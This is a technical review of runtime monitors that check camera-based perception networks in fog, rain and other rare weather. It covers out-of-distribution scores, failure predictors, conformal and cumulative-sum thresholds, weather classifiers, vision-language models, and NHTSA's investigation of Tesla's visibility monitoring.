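Some researchers think a monitor should accept images taken in bad weather. Their test, called *full-spectrum detection*, requires a monitor to flag unfamiliar kinds of object but accept familiar ones whose appearance has changed. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* justifies this on the grounds that machine learning is meant to work beyond the exact conditions of the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that includes such a test, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a network should still recognise as a dog.

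The same alarm can therefore be a success in one paper and a mistake in another:

| Image | Flag anything unusual | Full-spectrum detection | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in unfamiliar fog, found | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Pedestrian in unfamiliar fog, missed | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Pedestrian in clear weather, missed | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

The second row is a serious problem for full-spectrum detection in a car. The network *should* find a pedestrian in fog, but if it misses her, a monitor that accepts the image does not protect her. The full-spectrum standard makes more sense for a monitor meant to find new kinds of object for engineers to label.

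Grading a monitor on the network's errors also has a weakness, because a network can get an image right by luck in conditions where it often fails. If it is right on 71% of images in dense fog, and its errors are independent, it has a 3% chance of being right on ten images in a row. A driver may reasonably want a warning about the fog as a whole, even though each alarm on a correct prediction counts against the monitor.

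The full-spectrum tests showed how much existing detectors depend on appearance. In one test, a network learned handwritten digits and its monitor had to flag images of letters. A monitor that used only the network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.89 when all the ordinary images came from the same collection as the training data. Its AUROC fell to 0.33 when it also had to accept digits from house numbers and another handwriting collection.

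The remedy in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* is a score called SEM:

SEM = log p(high-level features) − log p(low-level statistics)

SEM treats an image as unusual when its score is low. High-level features reflect both content and appearance, while low-level statistics mostly reflect appearance, so subtracting the low-level score from the high-level score should leave mainly content. SEM raised the AUROC for letters to 0.97. The improvement was small for photographs of objects, where the monitor had to accept corrupted versions of familiar objects. SEM still missed 87% of the unfamiliar objects most like the training data, compared with 89% for confidence.

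The near-perfect result for low-level statistics, which seemed to support Ferreira and colleagues, comes from the same work. But that test involved telling handwritten digits apart from letters, clothing and photographs, a much larger change than a little haze on a street.

### Detectors that react more to appearance than to content

To separate content from appearance, Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 photographs of unfamiliar objects that otherwise resemble the training images. They chose the 637 classes by hand and removed mislabeled pictures. They then compared the detectors' scores on these photographs with the scores on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. An AUROC above 0.5 means that a detector usually scored the unfamiliar objects as more abnormal than the familiar ones.

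| Familiar objects shown as | Confidence | Energy | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 0.555 | 0.515 | 0.464 | 0.397 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.359 | 0.369 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.318 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors fell below 0.5 for renditions and sketches. They usually rated a sketch of a familiar animal as more abnormal than a photograph of an object the network had never learned. In another example, zooming in on an ostrich left the network 98% confident of the right answer. ViM scored the original picture as more normal than 99% of the unfamiliar objects, but the zoomed-in picture as more normal than only 62% of them.

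These results are evidence against the general claim that weather escapes detection. If detectors react strongly to appearance, they should raise many alarms in unfamiliar weather, including false ones when the network performs well. But the results don't settle the question for input monitors, because all nine detectors use a classifier's internal values or output. A sketch also differs from a photograph far more than a wet road differs from a dry one, and none of the tests included a condition that was rare in training.

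A change in appearance can also make a detector rate an image as either more or less unusual. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on networks with random, untrained parameters, for which no image is more familiar than another. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images as unusual and to score noisy ones as especially normal. A detector that is sensitive to appearance may therefore still fail to flag some changes in it.

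Weather might also escape a monitor because some researchers, following the full-spectrum standard, want it to. A score like SEM deliberately removes evidence of changed appearance, so an engineer who chose it for its benchmark results could end up with a monitor that lets fog through.

### Learning from a network's past failures

A monitor that takes only the image as input can still be specific to one network if engineers train it on that network's mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) describe such a monitor, ALERT, in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. They run the vision system on labeled images, record its accuracy on each one, and train a second program to predict that accuracy from general properties of the image, such as colour, texture, edges and layout. The second program is a classifier if the vision system's answers are simply right or wrong, and a regression model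 if accuracy is a continuous measure, such as the share of pixels labeled correctly. Once trained, ALERT needs only the new image and can reject it before the vision system runs.

This avoids the problem with networks A and B. If B fails in moderate snow and A does not, only the training data for B's monitor will link moderate snow to errors. But engineers have to retrain the monitor whenever they change the network.

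Zhang and colleagues tested ALERT on several tasks, including labeling every pixel of a scene, estimating a camera's orientation and predicting how memorable a picture is. They used half the images for training and half for testing. On pictures from a ground robot, ALERT flagged those with strong shadows or bad exposure and kept those with good contrast. Rejecting the flagged images raised accuracy on the rest.

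Zhang and colleagues argue that recognising a bad result is often much easier than producing a good one, so engineers can't always use the information that predicts a failure to prevent it. For example, knowing that many of the thousands of pixel labels in a street scene are wrong does not reveal the right ones. A program may also recognise that red can't be judged in a grey photograph, but still be unable to work out the colour.

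Others have applied the idea to moving robots. *Introspective Perception* describes a method, used on a small camera-guided drone, that learns to predict a vision system's failures directly from sensor data. A survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describes a similar system for cars by Hecker and colleagues. It predicts from the camera image whether conditions are too difficult for a particular driving network. Hecker and colleagues name bad weather and poor light among the usual causes of failure.

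Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016) proposed recording how well a robot's perception had worked at each location, so that the robot would drive itself only where it was confident and otherwise ask a person for help. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed the prediction of perception performance further in *Learn from experience*. Such records suit vehicles that repeat a route, but averaging them can hide poor performance in rare weather. If a pedestrian detector finds 95% of people on 99 clear visits and 50% on one foggy visit, it averages 94.6% at that location. A monitor that relied on the average alone would allow the robot to drive itself in the next fog.

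### Why rare conditions supply few failures

To learn that fog harms a network, a monitor needs foggy images that the network gets wrong. BDD100K has 130 foggy training images, but networks make unusually few mistakes on their training data. The classifier that misclassified 127 of 50,000 images had an error rate of 0.25%, which would produce an average of 0.3 failures in 130 images. A pedestrian detector in fog would surely make more mistakes, but its errors on training images would still be a poor guide to its errors on new ones.

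Images kept out of the network's training are better for teaching a monitor to predict the network's mistakes, but the validation set of BDD100K has only 13 foggy ones. If the network fails on 30% of those and on 10% of all 10,000 validation images, the monitor has about four foggy failures to learn from and almost 1,000 others. A monitor trained to minimise its average error will mostly learn from the others. Four failures are also too few to show whether fog or darkness caused the mistakes, since about half of the images were taken in the dark.

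Artificial fog can produce more examples of failure, but simulation only covers hazards that someone thought to include. A monitor that looks for unusual images could still raise an alarm for other hazards, so it complements a monitor that looks for wrong predictions.

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues derive upper limits on how often a failure predictor misses failures and how often it raises false alarms. Their method requires only a set of training environments and the ability to run the robot's control program, not access to its inner workings. But the error in a particular kind of weather can exceed a limit on the average error over many environments.

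### The case for keeping the monitor independent

A monitor that never uses the perception network suits buyers who cannot inspect that network, and it remains usable after the supplier updates the network. Zhang and colleagues add that rejecting a bad image early saves the computation needed to process it. They also argue that a network's designers cannot foresee everywhere customers will use it, so a confidence measure built into the network may not work everywhere.

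The stronger argument for safety is that whatever disrupts the network can also disrupt a monitor that depends on it. In the runway experiment, small amounts of noise caused errors that the internal-value monitor mostly missed and the input monitor always caught. But even a monitor that is independent of the network can fail at the same time, because both may use the same camera, and fog can hide a pedestrian from both.

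An input monitor that works without running the network also has less information to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network's own confidence may be quite reliable because it reflects how the network works. They expect the monitor and the network's confidence together to predict failures better than either alone, if the system can run the network first.

### Setting the threshold by a stated error

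Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, keep an image-based score but set its threshold based on the network's errors. Their network, trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, guides a simulated aircraft along a runway by estimating its heading and distance from the centre line. In 20 runs where rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse and the aircraft left the runway every time.

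The monitor's score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear images. Sinha and colleagues set limits based on how much prediction error the controls can tolerate, 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position, rather than on how unusual an image is. They then record calibration runs in varied weather and note the autoencoder's score when the network first exceeds either limit. These scores show how high the reconstruction error typically is when the network begins to fail.

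Suppose 49 calibration runs contain such a failure. Engineers sort the 49 scores and let the monitor raise an alarm once a new score exceeds the fourth-lowest. The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the chance of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

where n is the number of recorded failures and δ is the risk setting. Here δ is 0.08 and n is 49, so the limit is 10%. The guarantee holds however badly the score tracks the network's errors, but a bad score will cause many false alarms.

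Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on another 900, with rain, snow and darkness among the conditions. The measured miss rate stayed below the permitted rate at every setting. False alarms, meaning alarms in runs where the network never exceeded its error limits, were close to zero even when the permitted miss rate was only 5%. The aircraft braked to a stop after an alarm. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, it never left the runway, and more than 80% of the interrupted runs would otherwise have ended in failure.

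This is the best result for an input monitor at catching harmful weather, and the monitor needed far fewer labeled examples than training the network did. But the guarantee requires the weather during use to follow the same distribution as the weather during calibration, and it weakens as the two diverge.

The guarantee also applies only to the miss rate across all failures together. If fog causes one failure in 50, a monitor can miss every failure in fog and still have an overall miss rate of 2%. A separate guarantee for fog would need foggy failures to calibrate on. By the formula, guaranteeing a miss rate below 5% requires at least 20 such failures, and below 1% requires at least 100. Rare conditions are again the hardest to cover, even though the threshold now depends on actual errors.

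### Predicting danger instead of errors

A wrong prediction does not always put a vehicle in danger. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring the danger directly. As an example, they simulated a cart that balances a pole and changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, which made the cart's movements very unlike those in training. In many of these settings, the small network controlling the cart still kept the pole upright, so an alarm for unusual data would have been unnecessary.

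One monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. It then calculates a safety margin, the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the distance the vehicle must keep. Since the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an allowance based on recent prediction errors.

The allowance adapts as the vehicle moves. It covers all but a share δₜ of the recent errors, and after every step

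δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. Each excess lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance more cautious, and each step without one raises it by 0.0005. Nine good steps therefore balance one bad one, and in the long run errors exceed the allowance 10% of the time, whatever happens to the data. Over a run of 200 steps, the guarantee is weaker and limits the average chance of an excess to 20.5%.

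Lin and colleagues also retrained the position predictor on movements it had predicted badly. They tested the monitor on a simulated model car that uses a laser sensor to steer through hallways and on a simulated race car in traffic. Recall is the share of approaching violations that the monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Test | Measure | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
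|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | Recall | 48% | 56% | 94% |
| | Precision | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Strong laser noise | Recall | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| | Precision | 97% | 61% | 79% |
| Five other cars | Recall | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| | Precision | 71% | 54% | 59% |

When laser beams were missing, most of the improvement came from retraining, which requires examples of the new situation. A vehicle that encounters a condition only once in thousands of drives would collect those examples slowly.

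A larger obstacle to using this method in bad weather is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has error-free knowledge of the vehicle's position and every obstacle. They do this to separate safety monitoring from perception, but perception is the part that fails in fog. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, she will not be on the list of obstacles, and the monitor will calculate a comfortable safety margin as if she were not there.

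## Using successive frames and direct measurements of weather

Most of the monitors described so far evaluate one image at a time. Because fog and darkness usually last for minutes, a monitor could also combine evidence from successive images. A haze too weak to stand out in any single image might stand out across several hundred. Engineers can also measure the weather directly, with a classifier trained to recognise fog or a sensor that responds to rain, instead of testing whether an image is unusual.

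### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose haze raises a monitor's score by one standard deviation, a d of 1. The average of 16 independent scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same haze raises the average by four of its own standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detects 95% of hazy stretches using the average, compared with 9% of hazy images using single scores.

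Averaging requires engineers to choose in advance how many images to combine. The cumulative-sum detector, often called CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + score − allowance)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance is slightly more than an ordinary score, so S tends to fall back to zero in ordinary conditions and climb when scores stay high. If ordinary scores average 0 and the allowance is 0.5, then successive scores of 0.2, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.9 give S values of 0, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.7.

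If the scores follow a bell curve and ten independent images arrive each second, a threshold of about 8.6 produces one false alarm an hour. The detector then detects the haze after about 18 images, or 1.8 seconds. A monitor that checks each image separately, with the same limit on false alarms, flags only 0.12% of hazy images, so it takes almost a minute and a half on average.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that if engineers know the exact distribution of scores before and after the change, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay than this detector for the same time between false alarms. Engineers don't know that distribution for weather that nobody has recorded. They can instead design the detector for the smallest shift they want to detect, but it may miss smaller shifts.

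Any fault in the score also affects the running total. If mild fog lowers the reconstruction error, S stays near zero however long the fog lasts, and the monitor misses it unless engineers keep a second total for unusually low scores.

### Turning scores into bets

The threshold for a running total depends on the shape of the score's distribution, which is often unknown. Conformal methods don't require knowing that shape because they use only the ranks of the scores. Engineers set aside some ordinary images for calibration and compute their scores. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. If 51 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.025.

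If the new images resemble the calibration images and all of them arrive in random order, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, because reordering them would make no difference to their probability. A run of small p-values is evidence against this assumption, and a martingale measures how strong that evidence is. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the martingale as the money of someone who makes fair bets against exchangeability. One version starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every image by

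ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With an ε of 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Because the bets are fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000 if the data really are exchangeable. That holds however long the monitor runs. *WATCH* (2025) contrasts newer tests of this kind, which engineers can stop at any time, with classic methods that often required them to fix the stopping time beforehand.

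### A test in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied these ideas to emergency braking in the CARLA driving simulator. A perception network estimated the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a second network controlled the brakes. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100. The perception network and the monitors were trained on 8,160 images with settings from 0 to 20, so the training data included light rain but nothing heavier.

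The first monitor uses a variational autoencoder to rebuild each image several times, computes a p-value for each rebuilt copy, and feeds the logarithm of the resulting martingale into a cumulative sum. The second uses a network trained to map ordinary images close to a central point, and takes each image's distance from that point as its score. Its martingale combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 images.

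In the test, the car approached at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour while the rain gradually increased. The rain passed the limit of 20 in 92 of the 200 drives. Each monitor was tested with six combinations of settings, and neither missed the heavier rain or raised more than two false alarms in the other 108 drives. The average delay ranged from 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1 second at the simulator's 20 images a second. The best combination without false alarms used the distance score and 20 images, and its delay was 0.66 seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres.

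The monitors detected the change early. In 13 images, the rain setting rose by only 1 to 7 points. Early warning matters because in one drive the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the obstacle.

The test is less informative about false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos describe one drive that lasted about seven seconds. If all the drives were that long, the 108 without heavy rain add up to less than 13 minutes, and having no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they do not describe using separate drives for this search. The simulated road had little variety, yet a speed-limit sign produced small p-values in the autoencoder version because the autoencoder could not rebuild it accurately. Making more copies does not average out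 such an error, because they all come from the same image.

The distance score took about 2 milliseconds per image to compute, while the autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten copies and 75 with twenty. With twenty copies, the autoencoder therefore took longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested whether their method could detect lines painted on the road to mislead a steering network. The method raised an alarm in all 105 drives, although the car crashed in only 69 of them. Pooling evidence makes it more certain that the input is unusual, but not that the network is wrong.

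### Why neighbouring images add so little

The calculations for averages and running totals assumed independent images, which a car's successive images are not. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is ρ, and it fades steadily as images get further apart, then n images are worth about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.9, 19 images carry as much information as one independent image. Matching 16 independent images takes about 300, or 30 seconds at ten a second, and a car on a highway covers 900 metres in that time. The cumulative sum also slows down. To keep false alarms at one an hour, it needs a much higher threshold, and its delay rises from 1.8 seconds to roughly 20.

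A faster camera does not shorten the wait. Doubling the number of images per second still leaves it at about 30 seconds, because neighbouring images become more alike.

Some differences between ordinary scenes, such as pale desert or a worn lens, last for a whole drive. If they account for half of the variance in the score, averaging images from that drive cannot remove that half. Haze that shifts the score of a single image by one standard deviation then shifts the average score by at most 1.4 of the average's own standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor detects at most about 18% of hazy drives, no matter how many images it combines.

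Correlation between successive frames also invalidates the guarantee for conformal martingales. Cai and Koutsoukos note that in a continuous stream of driving images the martingale's value keeps growing even under ordinary conditions, so they use only a short window. They argue that images within a short window are approximately exchangeable if the camera records much faster than the scene changes. However, if the whole window shows one unusual but harmless scene, all of its p-values may be small.

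*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) similarly criticizes the classic cumulative sum for assuming that ordinary noise is known or stays the same over time, which is false in city driving. The paper's detector allows for ordinary conditions that switch between hidden states, with guarantees on delay and false alarms. However, it monitors errors in predicting where other road users will go. A car can measure those errors a few seconds later by observing where the road users went, but it never gets a similar check on whether its perception network missed a pedestrian in the fog.

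### Slow fog and long tunnels

Suppose fog thickens steadily over 20 minutes until it raises the score by two standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.5, the running total tends to fall back to zero for the first five minutes. Comparing each image with the previous minute would be worse here. It would let the monitor adapt to the landscape, but the monitor would adapt to the fog too, and the score would never be more than 0.05 standard deviations above its recent average.

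A long tunnel causes the opposite problem. A camera moving at 30 metres a second takes about 670 images in a two-kilometre tunnel. If the darkness raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations, no single image looks alarming, but the running total exceeds 8.6 after about nine images. The total reaches about 670 by the exit and then takes more than two minutes of ordinary images to return to zero. Resetting it after each alarm, as Cai and Koutsoukos do, shortens this recovery but produces a series of alarms inside the tunnel. A map of tunnels would let the monitor use a different baseline inside them.

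### Rare weather that arrives in runs

Pooling can detect that a familiar condition has become more common, which no single-image monitor can do. Suppose fog makes up 0.2% of the calibration images and always gets the highest scores. A typical foggy image then has a p-value of about 0.001. With an ε of 0.5, it multiplies the stake by almost 16, so three foggy images in a row raise the stake from 1 to nearly 4,000. If images arrived in random order, the chance of three foggy ones in a row would be 1 in 125 million.

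On a road, foggy images normally come in runs, as do images of a white truck that fills the view. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that weather persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the images a car records are not random draws from those data.

Engineers can allow for this by setting the threshold on whole drives. The earlier limit on detecting familiar conditions then applies to drives instead of images. If one calibration drive in 500 is foggy and the monitor is allowed to raise an alarm on only one drive in 1,000, it can catch at most half of the foggy drives. A monitor that combines evidence across drives could still detect that a car has moved to a foggy coast, but only after several foggy mornings.

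### Checking the operational design domain

A domain monitor checks explicit rules, such as a minimum visibility or a ban on driving in snow. Engineers can inspect these rules and, as Dario and colleagues note, potentially certify them, which is much harder with a learned score. The rules can also flag conditions that are already familiar.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* how car makers use operational design domains. The international standard ISO 34503 organises possible conditions into a tree covering roads, weather, light and traffic. The manufacturer declares which conditions its system supports. Outside those conditions, the system should refuse to start or promptly begin a safe fallback.

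EASA, the European aviation safety agency, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition of the domain, so the definition covers weather and light. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA's 2024 guidance also stresses the need to detect data unlike the training data, and EASA recommends collecting training data that represent the domain. If developers follow that advice, weather outside the domain will be absent from the training data rather than rare in it, which makes it easier to detect. The advice helps less with weather that the domain permits but that seldom occurs.

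A rule is useful only if the system can measure what the rule refers to. In the runway study, the domain excluded bad weather, but the dataset had no weather records to check. Each image had an estimated time of day, which could have allowed a rough daylight check. The domain also required a fully visible runway, which an aircraft cannot confirm from its position and attitude.

### Weather classifiers

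Engineers can train a network to classify the weather in an image. Besides triggering alarms, a good classifier could be used to adjust an object detector to the weather. Taylor and colleagues adjusted the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. On photographs of real traffic in bad weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. Using a separate threshold for each type of weather kept the miss rate at about 19% in every type. But this method requires the car to identify the weather correctly, and their camera-only weather estimators did not separate fog from other weather.

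Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification*, obtained much better results, at least on their own images. They kept only the first nine layers of a standard vision network, because later layers tend to ignore the appearance of objects, and trained it on 120,000 pictures split equally among sun, rain, snow and fog. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.8% on their own test images but between 79% and 94% on four other collections.

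The drop can be larger on roads. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, trained four networks mainly on weather photographs taken away from streets and tested them on street scenes. They then adapted the networks using street images without weather labels. In this step, another network was trained to identify from the weather network's features whether an image came from the original collections or from a street, while the weather network was trained to produce features that made this difficult. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four networks.

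| Weather | Original collections | Street scenes | Street scenes after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97–98% | 44–78% | 50–64% |
| Rain | 89–97% | 49–57% | 67–76% |
| Snow | 96–98% | 25–73% | 90–98% |
| Fog | 94–95% | 70–94% | 96–100% |
| Sand | 89–91% | 78–93% | 85–89% |

After adaptation, the networks recognize nearly all the fog, but they also label between 36% and 50% of the clear images as bad weather. A car that slowed down whenever bad weather was detected would drive slowly for much of a sunny day. For one network, accuracy in clear weather fell from 78% to 64%, although Maghsoumi and colleagues say it is preserved. They also used accuracy on the street scenes to decide when to stop training, which requires weather labels and probably makes the results somewhat too favorable.

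Rain is the hardest kind of bad weather to recognise here, as it was for most of the pretrained vision networks on real roads. Light rain may leave little trace except a darker road. For glare and partial effects, the most detailed figures come from Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*. Their networks estimate twelve properties of a scene separately, so an image can have fog, falling rain and a wet windscreen at once. The best of them achieved these F1 scores on 25,000 of their own test images:

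| Property | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Type of weather | 99.4% |
| Intensity of the weather | 99.1% |
| Visibility | 98.7% |
| Glare or reflections | 98.8% |
| Water on the windscreen | 99.6% |

On three outside datasets, the same network scored 81%, 90% and 98% for the type of weather. Ouattara and colleagues found no established outside datasets for the other properties, such as glare and intensity, so nobody knows how far those scores would fall on another camera. Some apparent errors in weather type arise because one outside dataset counts fog with rain or snow as fog, while their own labels record precipitation separately.

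The networks also use clues such as umbrellas and winter coats, which may improve accuracy in a city but would be absent from an empty highway. The smaller versions are fast enough for practical use, processing 25 to 30 images a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns text. It is attractive for rare weather because engineers can ask it about a new condition without training another classifier. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested this approach on real driving images, with 100 images for each combination of weather and time of day. An answer of "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the most detailed results.

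| Condition | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |

Two other models recognised only 4% and 5% of light fog at night. Input monitors were also weak in light fog, although the two models did not have to decide whether the fog was unusual.

Asking the model about several successive images may not help much, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and the model will probably make the same mistake on most of them. If its errors were independent, a model with 9% accuracy on foggy images would report fog at least once in ten such images 61% of the time.

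Weak visual evidence also causes errors in rain. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) reports perfect accuracy for snow on highway cameras and more than 90% for clear weather, but its model mistook some rainy scenes for clear ones. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) reports that light fog can also be mistaken for rain.

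Ünal and colleagues tested four models on 232 elements of a driving domain, including 12 weather conditions, with ten pictures of each. Recall for weather was 77% for Llama 4 Maverick, 72% for GPT-4o, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32% for Molmo-72B. The best recall over all 232 elements was 73%, which they consider too low for a car to rely on alone, though they think the models could help people check routes in advance. Newer models may do better. Most pictures showed daytime scenes, and because each had only one label, the test could not measure false alarms. The best prompting method required five queries per image and more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions, which would be slow and expensive in a moving car.

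A model can answer questions about the weather correctly without relying on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested models on driving in bad weather, and the strongest answered about 76% to 78% of questions correctly. All of them did better at night than on clear days, even though clear scenes are visually simpler. At night, "yes" is usually the right answer to questions about headlights or slowing down, so a model can score well by favoring that answer. Moondream, a small model, got only 37% of the clear scenes right because it kept recommending precautions for bad weather. As a monitor, it would raise far too many false alarms.

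### Measuring weather with other sensors

A separate sensor can detect weather without any foggy or rainy training images. Many cars have a rain sensor that shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much the glass reflects back. Water on the outside lets some of the light escape, so the reading falls. The sensor detects water on one patch of glass but not a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped.

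Fog affects lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because droplets scatter the pulses. Distant objects disappear from its readings, and false points may appear nearby. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog with little loss. If radar detects a large object 80 metres ahead and the camera's perception network detects nothing there, the disagreement is a warning even if nobody has identified the weather. A car that relies on cameras alone, as Tesla's newer models do, cannot make this comparison.

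Sound is another source of information about the road. In their review of earlier work, Ouattara and colleagues mention a system that classifies road surfaces, including slippery ones, from noise recorded on board, with an accuracy of up to 98%. They also describe a system that estimates rainfall from fixed road cameras with an average error of 0.89 millimetres an hour. A car can identify low sun without a weather sensor by calculating the sun's position from the time and the car's location and heading, but it still needs the camera to find out whether clouds or buildings block the light.

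Weather reports cover whole regions and can warn of bad conditions before a car sets off. Maghsoumi and colleagues explain that these reports are often too coarse to include a local bank of fog, a brief cloud of dust, or snow left on the road after the sky has cleared. A fog warning could still justify a lower alarm threshold that day.

### Conditions someone has to name

All the direct methods except cross-checks between sensors require someone to list the condition in advance. A classifier whose only classes are sun, rain, snow and fog must assign wildfire smoke to one of the four. It might label the smoke as fog, which would at least lead to caution, or as sun. A vision-language model can report smoke without a new classifier, but the car's rules must still specify what to do about it.

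Engineers must also decide how severe a condition has to be to count. "No fog" is too imprecise for a rule, because air always contains some moisture and haze increases gradually. Ouattara and colleagues found that labelling intensity was highly subjective, with no clear boundary between average and high. They are therefore building a dataset that links road-camera images to measurements from nearby weather stations. Engineers could then replace words like "heavy" with visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres an hour.

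Dividing weather into levels requires examples of each level. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) divides fog into five levels, from clear to very heavy, and generates synthetic examples from the Waymo driving collection. It trains a separate perception network for each level, which raises recall in very heavy fog from 7.6% to 23.2%. A car using this method would need a fog monitor to select the right network. Even with a perfect monitor, it would still miss more than three quarters of the objects in very heavy fog.

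## The United States investigation of Tesla's visibility monitoring

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver supervises. It perceives the road through cameras alone, so Tesla added a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the United States road-safety agency, calls this monitor the "degradation detection system". NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust since October 2024.

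Tesla developed the monitor in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Cars without radar to check the cameras against depend more on the monitor.

### From four crashes to nine

Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of poor visibility. One killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Krisher's Associated Press article *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports that the fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Tesla says that FSD cannot drive by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. According to Krisher, NHTSA had previously focused on whether Tesla drivers were paying attention, but this investigation concerns what the software can do.

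The agency has since narrowed the alleged defect, which now mainly concerns the monitor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure to detect poor visibility or respond to it. By March 2026, the agency was investigating a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear, such as dust in the air or a light shining into the camera. The agency notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. The investigation is therefore unlikely to reveal much about wet roads or ordinary night driving.

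In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one. The number of crashes in the case had risen to nine, still with one death. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

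### Missed conditions and late warnings

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, with the same missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These cases are part of the hazard that remains despite monitoring.

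NHTSA joins the two kinds of failure with "and/or" and does not count them separately, although they have different remedies. If the monitor never detected the fog, Tesla needs a better score or a lower threshold. If it detected the fog but alerted the driver too late, the same score with a faster alert might have been enough.

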